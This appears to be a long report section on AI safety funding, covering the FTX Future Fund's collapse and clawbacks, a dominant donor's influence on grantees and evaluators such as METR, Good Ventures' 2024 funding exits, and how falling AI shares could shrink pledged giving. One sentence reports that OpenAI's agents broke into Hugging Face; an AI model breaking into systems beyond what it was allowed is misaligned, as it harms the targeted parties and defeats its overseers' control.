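Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund collapsed much faster. In late February 2022 it announced that it would give at least $100 million that year to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and could in principle give as much as $1 billion. The money came from FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and the fund's main funding areas included AI safety and biosecurity.

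To make grants quickly, the fund gave more than 100 people, whom it called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to award as they saw fit, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It also funded 69 of more than 1,700 applications from the public. By the end of June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI and $30 million for biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes, according to Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. By 1 September it had committed more than $210 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022).

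Most of the money went to organisations, but many grantees were individuals. In the June figures, 41 grants of at least $500,000 accounted for 83% of the total, while 119 grants of under $50,000 shared about $2 million. Some of the small grants paid people to change careers. One regrantor persuaded a law student to turn down a pending offer from a law firm and work on biosecurity, and the fund approved the money within 24 hours. The case did show what quick decisions could achieve, as the fund's staff said, but grantees who decide this fast have little time to check where the money comes from.

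FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw their money and the exchange could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned that week and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The $210 million included promises as well as payments, so grantees lost any money they had not yet received. They had a few days' warning, whereas Packard's grantees had watched HP's share price fall for two years, partly because FTX was a private company whose shares had no daily price.

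The collapse hurt organisations that had never received FTX money. Open Philanthropy, already the largest donor in these fields, now faced many more applicants for the same money. It paused most new commitments in AI safety and biosecurity while it reconsidered its standards, and it invited applications from grantees who had lost their FTX funding. Open Philanthropy grantees with no connection to FTX could therefore face delays because of the fraud there. Other donors did not simply replace the missing money.

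### Clawback

Grantees that had already received their money could lose it too. A bankrupt company's remaining property and its legal claims against others form the bankruptcy estate, which administrators manage on behalf of creditors. US law lets the estate claw back payments that the company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy if the company made them to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return, as with a gift. The Future Fund had opened less than nine months before the filing, so all its grants fell within the two years. A 1998 law protects some charitable gifts by individuals, but not gifts by companies or gifts made to defraud creditors.

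Lawyers for the FTX estate listed more than 1,200 charitable donations by the company and its affiliates. By spring 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing, according to a court-appointed examiner's report quoted by Open Philanthropy. They pursued the largest gifts first and concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth, but Open Philanthropy knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received demands.

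Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation for the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and several other projects, paid the most among the groups whose settlements are public. Its British and American charities together returned $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 and 38% of the $70 million. All of it came either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use. Effective Ventures then decided to split its projects into separate legal entities, partly because the affair had shown the drawbacks of keeping them together. When several projects share one legal entity, a claim over one project's grant can threaten the reserves of them all.

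The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, had received $1.25 million from FTX. ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside and returned it in 2024, minus legal and administrative expenses. ARC said the decision was easy because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were ready to replace it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academic research on existential risks, also returned all its FTX money.

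Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and had provided offices for AI safety researchers, could not do the same. It had received about $4 million in 2022 and spent almost all of it on the work FTX wanted to support. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, says it offered the estate about $700,000, a large part of Lightcone's assets, and that the estate refused without a counter-offer and sued. By then, Lightcone had asked its two largest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. Donors who fund future research may not want their grants to go to another donor's creditors.

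People disagree about what a charity in Lightcone's position owes. It took the money in good faith, did the work and kept nothing, and repaying the full sum might force it to close. But the customers had lost their savings, and the charity's cause had benefited from their money. Protecting every such gift would also let a failing company send its last money to favoured causes instead of the people it owed. According to Fortune (2025), the estate raised enough from its other assets to announce in 2024 that nearly all customers would get back what FTX owed them, although it valued their cryptocurrency at November 2022 prices. The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* reports that Bankman-Fried stole roughly $8 billion. The $70 million from charities was less than 1% of that, so the clawbacks mattered much more to the charities than to the customers.

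### What a grantee has left

Suppose a think tank spends $200,000 a month and has $2.4 million in the bank, which gives it 12 months of runway. A donor that has just gone bankrupt supplied 40% of that reserve, or $960,000, and the estate reclaims half of it, or $480,000. The think tank keeps $1.92 million, which is 80% of its reserve, or 9.6 months. In general:

runway left = R × (1 − f × c)

Here R is the runway before the collapse, f is the share of the reserve that came from the failed donor, and c is the fraction of that money the estate reclaims.

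The directors will not know c until they settle, which can take a year or more. A cautious board would freeze the whole $960,000 until then, as ARC did with its grant, and plan on its reserve lasting 7.2 months. The formula also leaves out money that the think tank has already spent, which the estate can claim too. If the failed donor had given another $1.2 million that was spent on salaries before the collapse, and the estate recovered half of both sums, the reserve would fall to $1.32 million, or 6.6 months.

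The think tank also loses income it had counted on. Suppose the failed donor had promised $80,000 a month and other donors provide the remaining $120,000. Before the collapse, income covered spending, so the reserve stayed intact. Now the think tank is $80,000 short every month. At that rate, its original reserve would have lasted 30 months, and the $1.92 million left after the clawback lasts 24. The think tank would have had to cut spending or find a new donor even if the estate had claimed nothing. If the other donors also stop making new grants, as Open Philanthropy mostly did in November 2022, and their existing grants run out, the think tank is back to 9.6 months of reserves.

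## How a dominant donor shapes the work while it stays

A dominant donor's grantees adjust what they propose, whom they hire and what they publish, often without being told to. This mission drift among grantees is hard for outsiders to detect, because a group that has moved towards its donor looks much like one the donor chose because it already agreed.

### How a grantee drifts

Mission drift usually starts before anyone applies for a grant. A director with several ideas and one likely funder will write up the idea that the funder will probably support. An adviser to large donors has described strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. This can happen without anyone at Coefficient Giving knowing, and grant databases don't record the ideas that organisations drop as a result.

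A donor can also shape an organisation's mission without causing drift, by deciding what work it wants before the organisation exists. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, describes a hiring notice from May 2026 in which Coefficient Giving said it would increasingly identify gaps in the field, recruit founders and start projects to fill them. One new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year.

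Renewals move existing groups further toward the donor's interests. If a group spends a third of its budget on the donor's favourite subject and shifts another tenth of the budget there each time it reapplies, the subject takes up 63% of the budget after three renewals, although no single application looked like a change of mission. The pressure is greater when income arrives in a few large grants. According to the same article, Redwood Research's tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. That need not mean a donor had cut Redwood off, since American charities often record a multi-year grant in the year it is promised. But one or two funding decisions determine much of the future of a group with income like this.

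The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation, wrote after it failed that the field had "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million. He had waited through six-month grant cycles without any contact, living on his own savings. He is a disappointed applicant, and AI companies had meanwhile released tools like his, so the refusal may have been right. Even if it was, long waits favour people who have savings or whose plans the donor is sure to like.

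Hiring makes the change hard to reverse. A group that wins a grant for one kind of research hires specialists in it, and they help to write the next proposal. Specialists in work the donor did not renew look for other jobs, sometimes after only a short delay in funding. The Good Science Project describes a study of research staff, often students and postdoctoral researchers, whose NIH grant was renewed at least 30 days late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* found that such delays lead to a loss of scientific talent.

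A donor's influence is hardest to observe in what grantees leave unsaid. The best-documented case in AI safety concerns access to companies, not money. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, assessed the internal systems of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says openly that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work, and few grantees have written as frankly about their donors. Any company could leave the exercise without METR saying so. METR contested relatively few of the cuts that companies asked for, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Careful authors drop weak claims anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions, but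 a flattering claim of the same quality might have stayed in.

### What it costs to move a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science*, by the economist Kyle Myers (2020), measures how much money it takes to change what researchers work on. The NIH sometimes issues targeted calls for research on particular subjects. Using NIH grant data from 2002 to 2009, Myers compared the wording of each call with the abstracts that applicants had already published, as the American Council on Science and Health explains. The more scientific language they shared, the closer he took the call to be to the scientist's existing work. He then modelled the decision to apply, accounting for how rivals' decisions affect each scientist's chances. If scientists apply to a distant call only when it offers much more money, the extra money measures how hard it is for them to change subject.

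Shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small change, requires four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the working paper's summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). These figures imply an ordinary grant of about $330,000 a year. Scientists responded much more to funding calls close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*. A donor who offers normal sums for a new subject will therefore mostly attract people already working near it, which supports the view that donors select researchers more than they redirect them.

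That conclusion may not carry over to a field with a dominant donor. NIH's applicants could also seek money for subjects of their own choosing, and the fourfold price is best read as a price relative to that alternative. Suppose the ratio stays the same as the alternative gets worse:

money needed to move = 4 × money available for the work the scientist prefers

A scientist who can get $330,000 a year for her own subject will want about $1.3 million to switch to another. If she can get no more than about $80,000 for her own subject, an ordinary grant of $330,000 is enough. This extrapolates well beyond Myers's data, but it agrees with resource dependence theory. Steering researchers is expensive when a field has many funders, but a sole funder may be able to do it with ordinary grants.

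Drawing researchers into a new subject can also damage their work. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work across millions of papers and patents, and found that the impact of new research falls steeply with distance. This "pivot penalty" applied almost everywhere in science. Myers is more favourable to targeted funding because it seems to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A donor who wants a new subject taken seriously might reasonably accept both the higher cost and the weaker early papers, as the first donors to a neglected field usually must.

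The evidence on charities is mostly case histories, which show that a donor can change an organisation's mix of work without changing anyone's mind. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2017, it wanted the Center to spend about a third of its budget on the worst possible pandemics. That third was about $2.7 million a year, almost exactly the planned increase in the whole budget, so the Center could take up the donor's priority without spending less on its other work. Groups that grow quickly on one donor's money can change in this way while every existing employee keeps doing the same job.

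### When AI wealth pays those who judge AI companies

Critics of AI safety argue that wealth from AI companies now supports the organisations that assess those companies and warn the public about them, a more serious charge than drift towards one donor's tastes. Crozier (2026) made this charge in September in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

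Bak-Coleman (2026) made a fuller case in November, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that want AI companies to let "meaningfully independent" evaluators work inside them, and traced how the organisations' staff and money connect. Page Hedley, who runs one of the twelve, Guidelight, had been a policy adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman stresses that he objects to the structure, not to any person's conduct. He asks readers to imagine oil companies whose investors' charities pay for the "independent" inspectors, and doubts that passing the money through a charity would reassure anyone.

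The most direct form of the conflict is owning shares. Suppose a safety group with a budget of $5 million a year accepts $10 million of Anthropic shares from an employee and cannot sell them yet. If the group then publishes a finding that lowers the share price by 5%, it loses $500,000, more than a month's spending. A group that sells shares as soon as it receives them has no such financial interest in the price. A group that depends on grants from a foundation with a large holding has a weaker and less visible interest.

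Kevin Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, alleges that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and now make up most of its portfolio. He concludes that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. Nobody has confirmed his valuation, and his conclusion would not follow even if the valuation were right. METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its donors, although its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. A billionaire who moves shares into a foundation gives up the personal profit, but the foundation still gains if the share price rises. Moskovitz's older fortune raises a similar concern because it came from Facebook, whose parent, Meta, also develops advanced AI.

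The OpenAI Foundation is both an owner and a grantmaker. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy published *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* in January 2026, the foundation held 26% of OpenAI's business, worth about $130 billion, and shared all but one of its board members with the company. A safety finding that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation $1.3 billion, more than the $1 billion it plans to grant in a year. The people deciding which researchers to fund would therefore have more at stake in the results than in the grants. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, presents the link as an advantage because commercial success increases the money available for charity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has a similar arrangement with the drug company it controls, but its board is fully independent.

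During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its restructuring, seeking internal messages about their organising and funding. Yet PICO California, a community network in the coalition of critics, accepted a $450,000 grant from OpenAI's foundation. Its director said the grant carried no unusual limits on advocacy and that PICO would keep pressing the foundation. One grantee's assurance is weak evidence, but it counts against the simplest version of the critics' case.

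Personal ties are harder to measure. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his position had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. The article's funding figures warrant some caution, because it puts Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes since 2011 at $336 million, less than the organisation committed to AI safety in 2025 alone.

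Its account of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on how well they manage risk, is more useful. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. Anthropic consistently comes first in the ratings, but SaferAI has lowered its score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. A reader cannot tell from the ranking whether Anthropic is the safest company or is favored because of these ties. The falling scores only partly reduce that doubt, because a biased rater could still lower every company's score.

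### METR's limits on its own donors

METR has gone further than most of the field in refusing money. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* says it cannot take gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" seems meant to cover an employee who recommends a grant from a donor-advised fund. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier described a looser rule, under which METR would take money from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

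The policy is expensive because METR competes with the companies for the same small group of people. Barnes wrote that difficulty growing the team was the main limit on METR's research, and that fundraising partly limited recruitment as AI companies' pay soared. METR's *Careers* promises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, but a non-profit has no shares to offer. METR must therefore match much of the companies' pay while turning away donations from people those companies have made rich, just as many of them prepare to give their money away. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

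The loss has not stopped METR from growing so far. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits "generous support from donors" for its hiring of researchers, an experienced chief operating officer and other staff between March and June 2026. METR's listed supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and people from the trading firm Jane Street. A less famous group, such as a new organisation with two employees and no published work, would find it difficult to attract such a range of funders because it lacks the reputation that drew funders from outside AI safety to METR.

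The ban also has gaps. It covers employees but not investors, and METR receives grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, which come from Tallinn's fortune. AI companies also give METR large amounts of free computing on their models for research and assessments. METR discloses this, but it does not publish how much each donor gives, so readers know where its money comes from but cannot calculate a concentration index. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more to that AI research group, including $26.1 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, $22.7 million of it general support. Outsiders can therefore see how heavily Epoch relies on Coefficient Giving.

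The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR wrote the test for staff working on a particular assessment, but Bak-Coleman applies it to the whole network of funders and evaluators. This is a stricter standard than METR set itself, though it may be the right one for an organisation that wants the public to rely on what it says.

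### The case for the dominant donor

Defenders reply that donors mostly choose people who already hold these views, such as researchers who entered the field because they were worried about AI. Myers's evidence on scientists fits that account. Nor has the money stopped grantees from criticizing Anthropic. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the non-profit had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors while racing to build AI that improves itself. The Center had received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. Another signatory was Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, whose only initial funder is Coefficient Giving.

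Irving's signature is strong evidence against the claim that Coefficient Giving's grantees must protect Anthropic. It is weaker evidence on whether they would criticise Coefficient Giving itself, whose strategy affects their work more than Anthropic's does. Saying that a donor chose people who already agreed with it, rather than changing their minds, also answers only part of the charge. If nobody funds the people who disagree, the field's consensus still partly reflects the donor's judgement. Agreement among ten experts funded this way is then less independent evidence than agreement among ten experts chosen in ten different ways.

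Another defence of concentration is that it raises quality. Few people can tell a promising AI safety proposal from a bad one, and a large grantmaker can employ several of them and have them discuss proposals with each other. Having many funders also raises the chance that a harmful project finds a backer, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five funders decide independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous project, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

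A single donor is more likely than a group of funders to leave a good project unfunded. If five funders each have an independent 50% chance of wrongly rejecting it, all five will do so only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), whereas a single funder would reject it half the time. By the same arithmetic, a group is more likely to fund a harmful project, because only one member has to approve it. Which mistake matters more depends on the project. A plan to publish dangerous capabilities should be subject to several vetoes, while an unfashionable line of theory should need only one willing funder. In practice both effects would be smaller, because AI safety's funders hire from the same circle and often share blind spots.

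In an interview reported by The Next Web, Alexander Berger defended philanthropy on the grounds that government would not move as fast and that, as for the companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also insists that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one researcher from Redwood and two from METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating. Without donors, OpenAI might have had to pay them or do without them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many small assessors are vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. A fee from the company under review creates a worse conflict of interest than a grant from a foundation that holds some of its shares. Berger makes a convincing case for philanthropy over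 company money, but he does not show that most of the philanthropy should come from one donor.

### Telling selection from steering

A change in a field's average opinion is not enough to separate steering from selection. Suppose 40 of a field's 100 researchers work on the donor's preferred subject, and five years later 70 do. If ten researchers switched to the subject, and 20 who worked on other subjects left and were replaced by newcomers who already preferred it, then steering accounts for at most a third of the change and selection for the rest. Making this calculation for AI safety would mean following named researchers over time, including those who left. Even then, some of those who switched may have done so because the evidence changed.

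A funder that scores proposals could test whether its grants change researchers' work or go to people who already share its priorities. It could compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it, who were probably very similar when they applied and saw the same evidence afterwards. If the funded group's later papers moved closer to the donor's stated priorities, judged by shared wording as in Myers's study, the money probably moved them. If both groups carried on as before, selection would be the better explanation. Only the donor has the list of rejected applicants, so the test depends on the donor sharing it.

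A change in the donor's priorities offers another test. When Open Philanthropy halved its yearly grant to the Center for Health Security in 2023, the Center had to decide what to protect. If it kept its work on the worst pandemics and cut older programmes, its staff had probably come to share the donor's view. If it cut the pandemic work first, it had probably been doing that work mainly for the grant. There is similar historical evidence from population control, where Frank Notestein changed his account of poverty within a few years of gaining a new patron, while working at the same institute.

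Self-censorship needs different evidence, because comparisons of published papers leave out the papers nobody wrote. An anonymous survey could ask grantees whether they had dropped a project or softened a criticism because of a funder, and whether they would repeat their answers in public. Evaluators could be tested more directly by having two organisations with different funders assess the same AI system with the same access and publish separately. A persistent gap between their verdicts would not show whether funders had influenced the evaluators or had chosen ones who already held those views, but the public could use it to decide how far to discount an assessment based on who paid for it.

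## Testing AI safety against the loss of its donors

The Ford and MacArthur foundations changed course after their founders died. AI safety's main donors are alive and mean to spend their money themselves, so a change of course by their successors is not the near-term risk. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna promise to keep giving until "we've moved the last dollar out the door". Tuna told Stanford PACS that the couple were approaching a rate of giving that would use up their fortune. Their letter sets no closing date, so their grantees, unlike the Gates Foundation's, can't plan for one.

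The field could lose money sooner in four other ways. A living donor could change their mind, AI shares could fall, politicians could make giving unpleasant, and the people who choose the grants could leave to work for AI companies. Research and advocacy have different donors, so each of these events would affect the two differently.

### When Good Ventures changed its mind

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of subjects and, by default, take up no new ones. The subjects it dropped made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that working on so many subjects had stretched its leaders too thin, and that they wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they felt more committed to. It also said that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and was not a judgement on the value of the work.

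The foundation told the affected grantees but did not publish a list of the affected subjects. Donors who might have funded the work instead had to compile one from forum posts, including answers to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a question posted a few months later for that purpose. The table combines those answers with the groups' own fundraising appeals.

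| Group | What it lost | Who stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Support for the discussion site LessWrong and its other projects | Survival and Flourishing Fund and public donations |
| Rethink Priorities, a research group | Money for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and probably on digital sentience | The Navigation Fund, for insect work only, through 2026; some short-term money for digital sentience |
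| Wild Animal Initiative | About half its budget | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | A donor that supplied 80–90% of its funding | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers | Grants for work with school pupils | Nobody, when it replied |

One sympathetic donor therefore filled most of the gap within months, much faster than anyone replaced MacArthur in nuclear arms control. The sums were small, and the Navigation Fund already cared about animals. But *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* described a commitment that was certain only until the end of this month, December 2026. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Cameron Meyer Shorb, the head of Wild Animal Initiative, now sees a large role for midsize donors. Meyer Shorb said that people in effective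 altruism, the movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

In AI safety, the exits affected research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern, some conservative policy groups, and Lightcone. Lightcone had an early warning in 2023, when Open Philanthropy awarded it $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and new projects (*Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, 2023). Good Ventures later stopped accepting any recommendation to fund Lightcone. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone as saying that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong well worth funding. Lightcone had also lost FTX, so two of its three biggest funders were gone. It later told supporters that it needed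 about $2 million for 2026 and expected to shut down if it could raise no more than $1.4 million.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, blames Moskovitz's concern for his own reputation. In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he says that from 2023 or early 2024 a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with him to argue for exceptions. Habryka had lost his own funding, and the hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one.

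Moskovitz accepted that reputation played a part but thought the word too narrow. He said grants also involve energy, attention, stress and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital". He also said he could not know all his grantees, yet could not escape responsibility for what they did. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a San Francisco group that later backed a controversial district attorney. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, though the grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for the district attorney.

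Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, gave a more limited explanation of the gap on the political right. He wrote that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of conservative advocacy, but that the boundary was fuzzy and might move. He said his team sent such proposals to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, but lacked promising projects. Habryka replied that those donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, so founders would still have reason to avoid the area. Muehlhauser agreed that the donors declined most recommendations, but said the groups often found money in the end.

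The exits can be seen as a correction or a betrayal. Moskovitz argues that nobody should have to pay for work he does not believe in, and that he had waited a long time for others to share the burden. When FTX started giving, he thought the field was at last getting several large donors, and after FTX collapsed he worried again about the lack of them. Habryka argues that unusual ideas had attracted talented people and other donors, including Jaan Tallinn, to the field, and that a donor who becomes wary of such ideas discourages far more work than it stops funding. Moskovitz was entitled to choose what to fund, but the lack of a published list of what he won't fund is harder to defend. If a donor supplies most of a field's money and people have to guess what it won't fund, some of them will drop work that it would have paid for.

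In October 2025, about 16 months after the announcement, Good Ventures became willing to fund research on digital minds again and to consider a wider range of conservative AI policy work case by case, but this would have been too late for any group that had closed in the meantime.

A repeat of the 2024 exits would now involve more money. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and biosecurity-related work in 2026, so a 10% cut would be about $100 million, as much as Macroscopic Ventures planned to give in the whole year. By the forecasts for all the main funders, everyone else together would give about $780 million, and they would have to more than double that if Good Ventures left entirely. The 2024 exits suggest that groups at the politically or intellectually awkward edge of the field would lose funding first. Groups without a second donor whose grants were about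 to expire would be next. Resolution has only one funder, but its signed base grant would protect it for a while.

Losing Good Ventures would hurt campaign groups less because they raise most of their money elsewhere. They are more exposed to a change of mind at Anthropic, which had supplied up to 40% of Public First Action's money by July 2026. Greg Brockman's recent decision to withhold his second $25 million from the rival group Leading the Future shows how quickly such a donor can withdraw support. If a campaign loses its money in September, money raised the following spring comes too late for the election.

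### When AI shares fall

Much of the money now promised to charity consists of shares in two companies. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into its wholly owned Public Benefit Fund. Employees have also pledged shares, which Anthropic matches three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the pledges and the match were worth $156 billion at $95 a share, or $144 billion at $87.64. The estimate excludes the seven founders' promises to give away 80% of their stakes. In its filing, Anthropic calls these promises "voluntary, revocable" statements of intent, with timing and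 recipients undecided.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The table shows the effect of an 80% fall in both companies' value. Turner's AOL Time Warner shares lost nearly 80% of their value before he could pay his pledge to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

| Promised or held for charity | Value in late 2026 ($bn) | After an 80% fall ($bn) | When the money can move |
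|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 74 | 15 | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | 70 | 14 | Mostly by mid-May 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | 119 | 24 | Part around mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 130 | 26 | Already making grants |
| Total | 393 | 79 | |

The dates come from lockups, agreements that stop insiders from selling shares for a set period after a listing. The lockup lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, though either could end sooner depending on when the company reports its results. If the share price collapsed before next spring, most employees would have less to give by the time they could sell. Those who can sell may still leave the money in donor-advised funds for years.

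The founders' row shows how much share prices alone can change a pledge's value. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at $79 billion on 26 October, based on the last private share price. Just over three weeks later, the same number of shares was worth $112 billion at the listing price.

Only part of this money would go to AI safety. Anthropic says its own safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, such as help with AI's effects on jobs. The employees' money is therefore the most promising source for independent researchers. If 10% of the $70 billion went to AI safety over ten years, the field would get $700 million a year. The 10% is only a guess. If the $70 billion fell by 80%, the field would get $140 million a year, slightly less than the $154 million that the listed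 funders other than Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

 

The best-known estimate of the whole wave of giving comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, who calculated in May 2026 that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. Alexander Berger told Asterisk's audience that he got a similar figure by assuming about $400 billion in assets and spending of 10% a year, but he warned that both inputs were very uncertain. Rob Reich pointed out that rich people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, the $393 billion in the table would yield about $6 billion a year for all causes combined, or $1.2 billion if the assets lost 80% of their value. AI safety alone was expected to receive about $1.8 billion in 2026. Reich also said Ransohoff's estimate could be too low, since donors who expect AI to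 end scarcity within ten or twenty years have good reason to give before then.

A crash would also hurt the field through Coefficient Giving. Berger argues that donors with cash today should spend faster, to fill urgent gaps until the new money arrives. If it never arrives, the new donors will have little to give, and Coefficient Giving will have less left than if it had spent more slowly.

Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, has asked how likely such a crash is. A standard model of share prices gives a rough estimate. With an expected return of 7% a year and volatility of 40%, near the top of the range that Petajisto's figures imply, the chance that the price is at least 80% lower after five years is about 4%. With volatility of 60%, which is plausible for a young technology company, the chance is about 21%. These figures are probably low for anyone who has to pay salaries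 during those five years, because the model leaves out sudden jumps and the figures don't count cases where the price falls that far and then recovers.

One reply to Chen was that money may matter less if AI shares collapse. If they collapse because the technology has stalled, the dangers recede and researchers have more time. But shares can also fall because of high borrowing costs, a price war or an accident that frightens customers and regulators. Internet use kept growing after technology shares crashed in 2000. If AI companies lost most of their value while their systems kept improving, the field would have less money for the same amount of work.

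Researchers who hired in expectation of gifts would suffer first, particularly at young groups whose donors are mostly AI company employees. Advocates would lose less through the Public Benefit Fund, because Anthropic has said nobody may use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. A fall would still affect them through Anthropic's own donations and employees who sell shares to support candidates.

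### Political pressure on donors and grantees

Critics of AI safety increasingly attack its donors as well as its arguments. In 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, used Nirit Weiss-Blatt's tally of donations to criticize the field, and OpenAI subpoenaed non-profits that had opposed its restructuring. A group with five employees that receives a subpoena has to pay lawyers and search its staff's messages, whatever the court eventually decides.

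The attacks became more personal in 2026 as Anthropic prepared to go public. Olson reports that the Trump White House sharply criticised effective altruism. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, compared how bad it is for an adult to die with how bad it is for an infant. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a student newspaper's investigation, alleged a premeditated campaign to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. It traced the jobs, donations and funders of people at two non-profits that had helped to organise an open letter from 1,300 AI company employees. Many of those ties are public, and some grantees publish their donors. Shared donors are to be expected in a field with so few, and they don't establish that anyone planned the events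 in advance.

Such attacks can still change what donors do. In 2024 Moskovitz listed "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" among the downsides of his giving. He also said he would explain individual decisions less because explanations gave critics more to attack, though he mostly meant critics within effective altruism. A donor under pressure may therefore become more secretive, which makes it harder for grantees to anticipate the donor's departure.

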